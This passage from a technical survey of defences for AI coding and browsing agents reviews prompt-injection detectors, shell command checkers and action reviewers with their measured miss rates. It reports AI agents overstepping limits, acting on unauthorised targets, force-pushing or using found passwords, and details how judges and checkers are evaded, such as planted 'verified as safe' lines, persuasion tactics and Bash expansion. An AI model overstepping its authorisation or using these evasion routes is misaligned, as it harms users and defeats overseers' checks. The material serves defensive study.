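Rahman and Kim asked their judge a more specific question, whether the page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. The judge flagged every reworded attack, but they call this result an upper bound because the prompt described the attacks in advance. They then gave the acting agent a similar list of forbidden behaviours. Its leak rate fell from 31.9% to zero, but rose to 48.8% when they removed "in any form" from the list. The judge's success may therefore have come partly from the description of the attacks,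 which a judge asked a general question would not have.

In the running example, the judge would receive the issue page and the request to fix a bug and run the tests. It could detect that a commenter wants the agent to run a script from an unfamiliar address. It could not determine whether the setup step is required, because the maintainers' instructions are in the README, which is a different tool output. An operator can add the README to the prompt, but that raises the cost and exposes the judge to more untrusted text.

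Attackers can also address the judge directly. Biswas added a line to each of about 210 attacks telling the classifier that the content was verified as safe. The judge then missed 31 attacks it had caught before, though it also caught 10 it had missed. Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 each caught more than 100 additional attacks with the line added, presumably because the line itself resembles an injection. This is a reason to run a classifier alongside a judge.

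### Measuring how an instruction relates to the task

AlignSentinel, the detector by Jia and colleagues, also compares a tool output with the user's request, but it uses a model's internal attention weights instead of asking for a verdict. These weights set how much the model draws on other tokens when it processes a given token. Each layer of the model has many attention units, called heads, and each head produces its own weights. Jia and colleagues observed that the model gives less weight to the user's request when it processes misaligned instructions than when it processes aligned instructions or plain information.

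AlignSentinel takes each token i in the tool output x and each token j in the user's request s, and collects the attention weights between them from every head in every layer. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, this gives a list z<sub>ij</sub> of L × H numbers. The simpler of two versions averages these lists over all token pairs:

z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> z<sub>ij</sub>

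A small neural network converts the average into three probabilities, for misaligned instructions, aligned instructions and text without instructions. The other version runs each list through part of the network before averaging, which preserves more local detail and generally works better. Jia and colleagues also found that training on three classes catches more misaligned instructions than training on two. They reason that aligned and misaligned instructions can use similar wording, so a network learns the difference better when it has to separate them explicitly.

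For each of three open models, the better version wrongly flagged about 1% of benign tool outputs and missed 2% to 3% of misaligned ones, averaged over eight kinds of application. When Jia and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B detector on four kinds of application and tested it on the other four, it missed no more than about 1%. They also used an automated search to alter attacks until the detector's confidence fell. The detector missed slightly more of the altered attacks than of the originals, but far fewer of the altered ones still worked on the model.

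These results are little evidence of whether AlignSentinel would catch a story that fits the task. GPT-4o generated the test data, and the misaligned examples deliberately redirect the agent away from what the user wanted. The stranger's comment is presented as help with running the tests, so its tokens might attend strongly to the user's request. The automated search changed tokens and did not invent a better story. Both versions also average over the whole output, so one hostile sentence in a long page can have little effect on the result. AlignSentinel needs access to attention weights, which commercial models generally do not expose, so many operators would have to run a second, open model.

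### Experiments that vary the persuasion

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) systematically varied the tactic by planting buttons and links in copies of six popular websites and justifying each with one of seven principles from research on human persuasion. Agents clicked them in 25% of runs on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

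Social proof, the claim that others have already complied, accounted for 18.1% of successful attacks, and appeals to consistency accounted for 17.9%. Appeals to a shared identity had the smallest share, 10.4%. An equal split would give each type of appeal about 14%, so a detector that looked only for authority and urgency would miss many successful attacks. Each attack also contained a known jailbreak technique, so it is hard to attribute their success to persuasion alone. Mentioning details of the user's task raised the success rate by up to nearly six times, and it also makes the attacker's request harder to recognize as unrelated to that task.

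Boots isolated one tactic more cleanly. An agent agreed to help with a limited job, and a second agent later pressed it to take a step the user had not permitted. In matched episodes, the second agent either did or did not cite the earlier agreement as a reason to comply. Citing it raised the share of episodes with unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. The test used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks.

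Korgul et al. and Boots measured whether agents gave in. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) also measured whether agents recognised the attack. An attacker model impersonated trusted contacts over long conversations and asked for money or private data. *SEA* recorded the first turn at which the agent identified the attack and kept refusing, or the maximum number of turns if it never did.

On the Chinese tasks, the average recognition turn was between 36 and 40 for all eleven models, although attack success ranged from 16.9% to 84.3%. Safety instructions reduced attack success against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, yet its average recognition turn stayed at about 40. An agent can apparently refuse a request without identifying it as an attack, so low attack success is not evidence of good detection. The agents also verified less than a third of the attacker's claims that the test tracked.

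He et al. repeated the tasks with explicit override instructions mixed into the conversation. The attack success rate rose to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. The explicit instructions may have made the attack easier for Opus to recognize.

*ClawSafety* (2026) includes a small direct comparison of phrasings, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read three false alerts on otherwise similar web pages. It recognised the two that told it to change a record. In one case it did so by checking the alert against four sources, which a judge limited to one tool output could not have done. It accepted the third alert, which only stated a discrepancy, and passed the false information on. The attacker did not need to give the agent an order because reporting discrepancies was already part of its job.

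### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI's alternative assumes that some deception will succeed. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it gives the worker rules and uses fixed systems to cap refunds and flag likely phishing. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

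With this approach, the system only has to detect that the agent is about to send an employee's name and address to an outside party, regardless of whether the meeting in OpenAI's example email took place. Rahman and Kim tested a stricter control, a list of approved destinations, which stops every leak to an unlisted address however the attacker words the request or encodes the secret. It also blocks legitimate transfers to unlisted addresses.

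Controls on sending don't prevent an agent from giving its user a misleading answer. The attacks on contract review aim to make the reviewer omit a clause or report something false, and the review then goes to the user, who is an approved recipient. The operator still needs a way to recognise such manipulation or check the answer.

Input filters can also remove low-effort attacks, and OpenAI's objection is to relying on them alone. In Biswas's tests, ProtectAI v2 caught 86% of 396 published jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged 1.3% of benign ones. The two Prompt Guard 2 models caught 92% and 99%, but wrongly flagged 17% to 20% of benign prompts. Heimann and colleagues wrote five simple patterns that caught 22% of planted review instructions and flagged only two of the 683 clean contracts.

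How much a filter helps depends on the model behind it. Without a filter, GPT-4o leaked nothing under Rahman and Kim's openly worded attacks, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 39 of 200 runs. Rahman and Kim also estimate, from five paraphrases of one attack that worked on GPT-4o, that an attacker who tries three wordings has about a 96% chance of success.

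## Checking a shell command before it runs

An attacker can reword a comment endlessly, but the agent must issue a command to do damage through the shell, and the harness can check that command before passing it on. Such a check usually has little context. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that receives the command, the project folder's location and some facts about the file system, but not the user's request or the conversation.

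Developers mainly use one of three methods: they search the line for forbidden text, parse it into its parts, or compare it with a list of approved commands and ask the user about any that aren't listed. The table applies these methods to three commands. The first runs a project's tests and then lists changed files, the second searches a notes file for a phrase, and the third runs a Python script. The forbidden text in this example is `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The last column shows what Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does in Manual mode when the user has added no rules.

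| Command | Rule against `rm -rf` | Syntax tree | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test; git status` | No match | Two commands | Asks, because of `npm test` |
| `grep "rm -rf" notes.txt` | Flags it | One search, with the phrase as data | Runs it |
| `python setup.py` | No match | One program and one file name | Asks |

### Forbidden strings

A string rule searches the whole line as plain text, so it flags the `grep` command for containing `rm -rf`, although `grep` only looks for that phrase and deletes nothing. The quotation marks make the phrase data, but the rule treats them like any other characters. Anyone who documents shell commands, or searches logs for them, would regularly run into this false alarm.

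The operator can require the forbidden text to come at the start of the line. The search then passes, but the rule misses any forbidden command after the first. For example, a rule against lines beginning with `git` does not match `npm test; git status`.

### Parsing the line

A parser splits the line much as the shell would, without running anything, and produces a syntax tree containing each program, its arguments and the operators that connect the commands. The tree for `npm test; git status` has two commands, so the checker can decide on each one separately. In the tree for the search, `grep` is the program and `rm -rf` is one of its arguments, so a rule about the program `rm` does not apply.

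Claude Code splits a command line at `;`, `&&` and several other operators. According to Anthropic's documentation, the line can run without asking the user only if every part is permitted. A rule that forbids a command applies if any part matches, even a command nested inside another. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* describes similar splitting in CodeBuddy, another coding agent.

In the first example, `git status` is on Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands, so only `npm test` needs approval. If the user selects "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone. If a later line combines `npm test` with another command, the other command still needs approval.

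Commands that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. Changing folders with `cd` is usually harmless, and so is `git status`, but Git can run scripts stored in the folder where it starts. Claude Code therefore asks for the user's approval before it runs a line that moves to a different folder and then calls `git`.

A tree shows which programs a command calls, but the checker needs more information to judge whether they are dangerous. Liu and colleagues' test data include a benign command that finds temporary files and deletes them with `rm`. This command does run `rm`, and it is harmless only because the files it deletes are temporary.

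CARE, the checker that Liu and colleagues built, therefore combines several kinds of evidence. It rewrites the command in a standard form, parses it and calculates four scores:

- s<sub>sem</sub> depends on the type of program and its options, and ranges from read-only access to destructive operations.
- s<sub>path</sub> depends on which files the command reads or writes.
- s<sub>pat</sub> depends on matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, most of them from public catalogues.
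- δ<sub>struct</sub> depends on suspicious structure, such as a command that hands execution to another program.

The total for a command c is a weighted sum:

score(c) = w<sub>sem</sub>s<sub>sem</sub>(c) + w<sub>path</sub>s<sub>path</sub>(c) + w<sub>pat</sub>s<sub>pat</sub>(c) + w<sub>struct</sub>δ<sub>struct</sub>(c)

The weights add up to one. CARE allows a command whose total is below a lower threshold and denies one whose total reaches an upper threshold. For totals in between, it denies the command if any single piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected file. It sends the remaining cases to an LLM judge, which has to deny the command when in doubt.

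The path score depends on the file and on whether the command reads or writes it. Reading a system file that contains the operating system's version adds little, while writing to a system start-up file adds a lot. Either reading or writing a file that holds secrets raises the score, since reading it may be the first step of a leak.

A weighted sum can hide one strong signal. If the four weights were equal, a command that scored 1 on one measure and 0 on the others would total only 0.25. The rule about strong evidence can stop such a command only if the command's total lies between the thresholds.

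### Allowlists

An allowlist approves known commands and leaves everything else to the user. Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules, and checks them in that order. The first match decides, so even a specific allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. The harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so persuasive text in the prompt can't change them.

Anthropic's security page also lists a check called command injection detection. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a Bash command that it can't fully analyse (Bash is a widely used shell). It still asks if an allow rule covers part of the command, such as a rule for all `git` commands. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because they are too long for the analysis to parse.

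This check finds commands that the other rules can't interpret reliably, and the user then has to judge them. Despite its name, it doesn't look for signs of an attack. Claude Code can skip the check for commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits access to files and the network.

Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default rather than Manual mode. In auto mode, a separate model reviews actions instead of the user, but the user's ask and deny rules still apply.

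An allowlist protects less when its rules are broader. `Bash(git log *)` permits only commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` permits every Git command, including ones that publish or delete work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample configuration. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules like this, because the first asterisk can match any Git subcommand and any options before it.

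Claude Code also applies allow rules more narrowly than deny rules when a path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). An allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either one. This causes some unnecessary permission prompts, but it prevents a link inside an approved folder from giving access to a file outside that folder.

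None of the three methods is much help in checking `python setup.py`. The command contains no forbidden phrase and parses without difficulty, and when Claude Code asks for approval, the user sees only the script's name. A rule that allows exactly this line would still allow it after someone changed the script. Claude Code's rules against reading particular files don't help either, because they apply to the agent's own file tools and to recognised commands such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens files itself.

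Ordinary installation commands have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues label `pip install -r requirements.txt` as safe, but it installs whatever packages the requirements file lists. A checker could read the script or requirements file first, which might have revealed the hidden recurring job in the setup script from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*. However, scripts can load other files or download more code, so the checker might have to follow a long chain of files and downloads.

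### What Bash changes after the check

Even a careful parser may check something different from what runs, because Bash rewrites a line before it starts the program. It replaces variable names with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files, and it removes the quotation marks that grouped words. For example, `wc -l src/*.py` counts lines in Python files. If `src` contains `a.py` and `b.py`, Bash starts `wc` with the arguments `-l`, `src/a.py` and `src/b.py`. Neither file name was in the text the parser checked.

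Claude Code runs this command without asking, because no option of `wc` can write to a file. For programs with more powerful options, including `find` and `git`, it asks when the line contains an unquoted wildcard, because the program could read the name of a matching file as an option (argument injection).

Adversa AI's *GuardFall* identifies this mismatch between inspected text and executed command as a general weakness of pattern-based guards. Ten of the eleven open-source agents that Adversa AI reported on in June 2026 left the path from agent to shell exploitable, including three whose guards the researchers could bypass. The Ridvay Code flaw described earlier also came from failing to account for a shell feature. Liu and colleagues cite a related 2025 vulnerability in Claude Code that let an attacker get past its validation of read-only commands, though reliable exploitation required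 untrusted content in the model's context.

CARE's conversion to a standard form reduces the mismatch but can't remove it. Bash sometimes inserts the output of other commands into a line, so a checker can't always predict the final line without running those commands. Liu and colleagues limit the conversion to steps that execute nothing.

Files can also change between the check and execution. When one of Claude Code's file tools opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. CARE has no such step and relies on other protections in the system.

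Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a Bash command "isn't a security boundary" around the program. The rule covers the usual way of calling the program but may not match other ways of running it. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the command is worded. UT Austin's slides similarly separate what an agent can touch, which the operating system should enforce, from when it must ask. Command rules are better suited to deciding when an agent must ask.

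### Measured error rates

Liu and colleagues compared CARE with other checkers on 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public attack collections, and 329 safe ones, mostly from a public set of everyday shell commands. The table shows some of the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The LLM judge is Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model that CARE also uses as its judge. Granite Guardian is an IBM model that screens text for harmful content.

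| Checker | Dangerous commands caught (of 220) | Safe commands flagged (of 329) | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 38 (17.3%) | 0 | 0.01 ms |
| Four-layer rule checker | 126 (57.3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 0.02 ms |
| LLM judge | 148 (67.3%) | 37 (11.2%) | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 181 (82.3%) | 151 (45.9%) | 17 ms |
| CARE without its judge | 167 (75.9%) | 6 (1.8%) | 0.34 ms |
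| CARE | 167 (75.9%) | 3 (0.9%) | 2.32 ms |

The regular expressions raised no false alarms, so string rules can avoid them if they are few and narrow. But they missed more than four in five dangerous commands. Granite Guardian caught the most dangerous commands but also flagged nearly half of the safe ones, perhaps because IBM did not design it for shell commands. CARE struck a better balance between missed commands and false alarms, but it still missed 53 dangerous commands, about a quarter.

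CARE sent only 23 of the 549 commands to its judge. The judge cleared three false alarms, all legitimate file copies between machines, and caught no additional attacks. Such a small difference could be due to chance. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since three false alarms in 329 commands are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of CARE to see which mattered, using the version without the judge. Removing the information about what programs and options do lowered the detection rate from 75.9% to 42.3%. Removing the file checks lowered it to 52.7%, removing the known patterns to 60.9%, and removing the syntax-tree layer only to 73.2%. Parsing prevents errors such as treating the phrase in the `grep` example as a command, but most of the detection comes from the information about programs and files.

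CARE did not keep its lead on attacks from other sources. In the main test, Liu and colleagues kept commands closely related to the test commands out of the tuning data, but both sets came from the same collections. They also tested the checkers on code from Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits, and an equal number of safe commands. There the 22 regular expressions had an F1 score of 81.5%, compared with 66.3% for CARE, because many exploits use stock phrases that string rules can match. On a catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, the LLM judge scored 83.6% and CARE 68.9%. So an operator can't assume that the best checker in one test will be the best against other attacks.

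In a further test of whether harm occurred, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B write 600 attack commands and ran them in an isolated environment. When CARE ran without its judge, 37.3% of the commands got past it and succeeded.

False alarms reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. Without a checker, the agent completed 57.3% of 300 harmless shell tasks. It completed 57.0% with CARE, 50.0% with the LLM judge, and 36.7% with Granite Guardian. When the agent had up to five turns per task, it could sometimes recover from a refusal, but Granite Guardian's 529 refusals still reduced completion from 65.3% to 49.3%.

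*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested a checker with an easier job, finding invalid commands whether or not they are dangerous. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs, and 1,986 of the commands were valid. The full checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

Two of the checker's tests, for correct syntax and for whether the program exists, raised no false alarms and caught half of the errors. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the checker had failed to extract from a program's help text. *Look Before You Leap* therefore lets the two exact tests block a command but only issues warnings for doubtful options. When the checker ignored the most ambiguous options, it still warned about 7.0% of valid commands. There is no comparably exact test for whether a command is dangerous, because that depends on the files involved and on what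 the user wants.

### Flaws in a tool's own code

The checks so far apply to a shell tool, which receives whole commands. Many other tools accept a value, such as a folder name, and build the command themselves, which can expose them to command injection through that value. Such a tool should pass the value as a separate argument, as CISA advises, and should also check the value.

Suppose a tool runs the tests in whatever folder the agent names. It can first reject any value that isn't an existing folder. It can then follow any symbolic links, confirm that the resulting location is inside the project, and pass that location to the test program as a separate argument. None of this requires judging whether an attacker wrote the value.

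Claude Code lets operators write deny or ask rules that name a parameter of a built-in tool and the value that triggers the rule. Each rule checks the value exactly as the model wrote it, so a rule against a model's short name doesn't match that model's full identifier. A rule also can't match a parameter that the model leaves out. Anthropic doesn't offer allow rules of this kind, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe.

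For more complicated checks, operators can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before carrying out a tool call. For example, a hook can extract the web address from a download command and compare its domain with an approved list. Anthropic recommends this over text patterns for `curl`, a common download program, because a pattern for an address beginning with "http://" doesn't match the same address with "https://". A deny rule blocks a matching call even if a hook approves it.

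Developers can also search a tool's source code for such flaws before releasing it. GitHub's code scanning examines proposed changes and flags unsafe commands and database queries that a program builds by joining strings. One of its engines, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and searches it for vulnerability patterns, as Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) explains. In MITRE's address-lookup example, the pattern would be a visitor's host name becoming part of a shell command.

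A second engine uses AI to examine how the code behaves and covers languages that CodeQL does not, such as PHP. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview of these detections in July, although they still need CodeQL to work. GitHub said in Help Net Security that its tools detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities between January and October 2026. That figure comes from internal data and doesn't show how many alerts were correct or how many flaws the tools missed.

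GitHub now also scans for weaknesses specific to AI applications. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced the prompt injection detection in July, and a broader public preview followed in October. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile* reports that the preview uses language models to find routes by which untrusted content can reach a model with access to tools or data. The preview also looks for agents with more capabilities than their task requires.

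The October preview only issues warnings, so a developer can still merge a flagged change. It also skips changes submitted from forks, the separate copies of a project that outside contributors to open-source projects usually work from, so it misses many of the changes they propose. Coding agents are often designed with a route from untrusted text to a shell. A scanner can flag that route but can't determine whether a particular command sent through it serves the user.

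## Judging an action against what the user asked for

An action reviewer compares a proposed tool call with the user's request, so it doesn't need to find the text that prompted the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a file that tells an agent to post `.env`, which often holds passwords and keys, to an outside address "for validation". A reviewer can reject that call without having seen the instruction, because the user never asked to send secrets anywhere.

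The same comparison can catch harmful actions that no attacker caused. Anthropic's engineers mostly worry about overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the user's goal but takes a step the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make a mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it took for a test copy.

The reviewer still has to judge how much a short request permits. If it reads requests too literally, it blocks ordinary work such as installing packages. If it accepts anything related to the task, it may approve the stranger's script in the running example.

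### Goal checks from OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check in OpenAI Guardrails, a set of safety checks that developers can add to their applications. Before a tool call runs, a language model compares the call with the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent requests both a forecast and a money transfer to an unknown recipient. The check flags the transfer. After a tool call, the model compares the returned data with the user's request, and it flags a weather report that also contains the user's bank balance.

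The check flags unrelated function calls, harmful operations the user did not request, and private or extra data unrelated to the request. It allows incomplete answers, refusals, related actions that help with the user's goal, and reasonable actions even if a better one exists. The model also outputs its confidence that the action is misaligned, and OpenAI's sample configuration sets the threshold at 0.7.

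The stranger's "required setup step" could pass as a related action that helps. In that case, the check would flag it only if the model regards downloading and running an unknown script as a harmful operation.

OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them misaligned. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none at that setting. In one misaligned example, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also retrieves a list of bank accounts. A test made of such obvious mismatches is weak evidence of how well the check catches attacks that fit the task. The check takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 4 seconds with GPT-5.

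AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, uses a language model to read the agent's steps, including its reasoning, and look for a change of goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe an agent that is planning a beach holiday when it reads a review site containing a planted instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an attacker. AlignmentCheck could stop the run when the agent starts on the summary, before it sends anything.

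On Meta's own benchmark, AlignmentCheck caught more than 80% of hijacked runs with a false positive rate below 4%. In the AgentDojo replay, it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, compared with 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2 and 1.75% for the two together. However, AlignmentCheck alone lowered task success from 47.7% to 43.1%, a much larger loss than Prompt Guard 2 caused, and it added considerable delay. These are 2025 results for older models, and the replay used only one attack template.

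Reading the agent's reasoning can reveal a hijacking early. But if an attacker has persuaded the agent that an action is legitimate, the agent may write a convincing justification for it, which becomes part of the reasoning that AlignmentCheck evaluates.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Codex limits how many decisions a reviewer has to make. Its main agent works in a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature in which a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user.

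Auto-review handles requests that would otherwise interrupt the user, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and browser visits to new sites. Actions that the sandbox already permits run without review. Auto-review only changes who decides on a request, so it gives the agent no new permissions of its own.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. The default policy requires it to block transfers of private data to untrusted destinations, searches for credentials, broad or lasting weakening of security, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

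A user's explicit request can justify an action that would otherwise look risky. If the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then considers the approval alongside the policy and can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In a separate measurement, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% are not necessarily false alarms because, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

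The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic dangerous actions that were overeager and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers running remote code, leaking secrets and uploading data. It fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They attribute the drop mainly to cases that were not serious enough to block. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

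In the running example, the stranger's command has to download a script. If the sandbox blocks network access, the agent must request approval. The reviewer may then receive the issue page among the tool outputs, which would let it trace the command to a stranger's comment but also expose it to the comment's persuasive story. A script already in the project folder might do damage inside the sandbox without being reviewed.

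### How auto mode sorts tool calls

Claude Code's auto mode reviews more of the agent's shell activity. Read-only tools, such as those that open files or search code, run without review, as do commands that match a narrow allow rule. Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as a rule for every Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

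Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect these edits later through version control, and that routine coding should not wait for a reviewer. Most other tool calls go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web fetches and file operations outside the project.

This reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a general language model with a long prompt. The model was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt describes which repositories and services the operator trusts, lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, and names some exceptions. The reviewer first checks the action against the block rules, then looks for an exception, and finally considers what the user asked for.

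The prompt tells the reviewer to judge an action by what it does, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script's contents. The reviewer should also treat commands joined by `&&` as a single action.

Under the rules for reading the user's intent, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches (separate lines of work in a project), and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

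In the running example, these rules suggest that the agent can install the dependencies in the README if the project's own package list declares them, because an exception covers that case. The rule against downloading and executing outside code would block the stranger's command, since the user never asked for that script. The same rule would block a script that the honest README told users to download and run, until the user specifically asked for that step.

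The review has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it does not flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before it decides. Few actions need this slower reasoning because most pass the first stage. The second stage can also reuse most of the computation from the first, because only the end of the prompt has changed.

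An agent can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation. In that conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the delegated task would always seem authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the handoff, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks its actions in case planted text misled it.

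### What Anthropic withholds from the reviewer

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a target was definitely the agent's own. It also removes tool outputs because hostile text usually enters the conversation through them. A separate scanner checks those outputs before the main agent reads them.

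Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's own account less likely to influence the decision. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

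Without tool outputs, the reviewer often can't tell where a value came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs or invented it, and the reviewer receives the same command either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect its reviewer from instructions planted in tool outputs. Codex gives its reviewer the relevant outputs and accepts the risk that they contain such instructions.

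The reviewer also can't judge code that it never receives. It can examine a script that the agent wrote, because the script's text was part of a tool call. A script that came with the project reaches the agent only as tool output, if the agent reads it at all. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which runs steps defined in a project's Makefile. For the same user request, the command deletes only temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

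Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. They tested six existing safeguards, including auto mode, and harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the safeguard. They ran auto mode with a different reviewing model from Anthropic's default, so its result doesn't measure the standard product.

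Giving so much weight to the user's messages creates another weakness. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode on a set of tool calls and found that it allowed every call when the instruction for it appeared in the user's input. That fits the design, because the user can authorise the action. But if a user pastes a stranger's setup instructions into the conversation and asks the agent to follow them, the reviewer may treat those instructions as the user's own.

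### Anthropic's March 2026 results

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls that Claude Code made for Anthropic employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it).

| Reviewer | Benign calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 | Exfiltration attempts missed, of 1,000 |
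|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch an action that the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms. Without it, the reviewer would have blocked about one benign call in twelve. However, it also released about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the exfiltration attempts that the first stage had caught.

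The 17% figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Anthropic published rates and not counts, but 9 misses in 52 is the nearest whole number. (6.6% of 52 is not close to a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged its results over several runs.) The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The true miss rate for actions like these could be below one in ten or close to one in three. For the synthetic exfiltration attempts, the same formula gives a narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, because that sample is much larger.

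The interval covers only chance variation. The 52 actions came from one company's staff, and they entered the set because an employee denied them or someone flagged them afterwards. The set is missing overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might also be more likely to miss those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history, although the user did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

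Anthropic considers these results a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude Code without any checks. It concedes that auto mode may be worse for people who carefully examine every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the reviewer had too little information about the environment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these conditions with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old branches, delete stored files or restart services.

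The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets their wording could cover, and whether those targets belonged to a low-impact or high-impact system. One request named the exact job to cancel, while a vaguer one mentioned that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Fixed rules about ticket numbers, owners and systems determined which targets the user had authorised.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets the user had not authorised. Auto mode missed 81.0% of these unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

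| How auto mode handled the action | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sent it to the reviewer (160 actions) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Allowed it as an in-project file edit (93 actions) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
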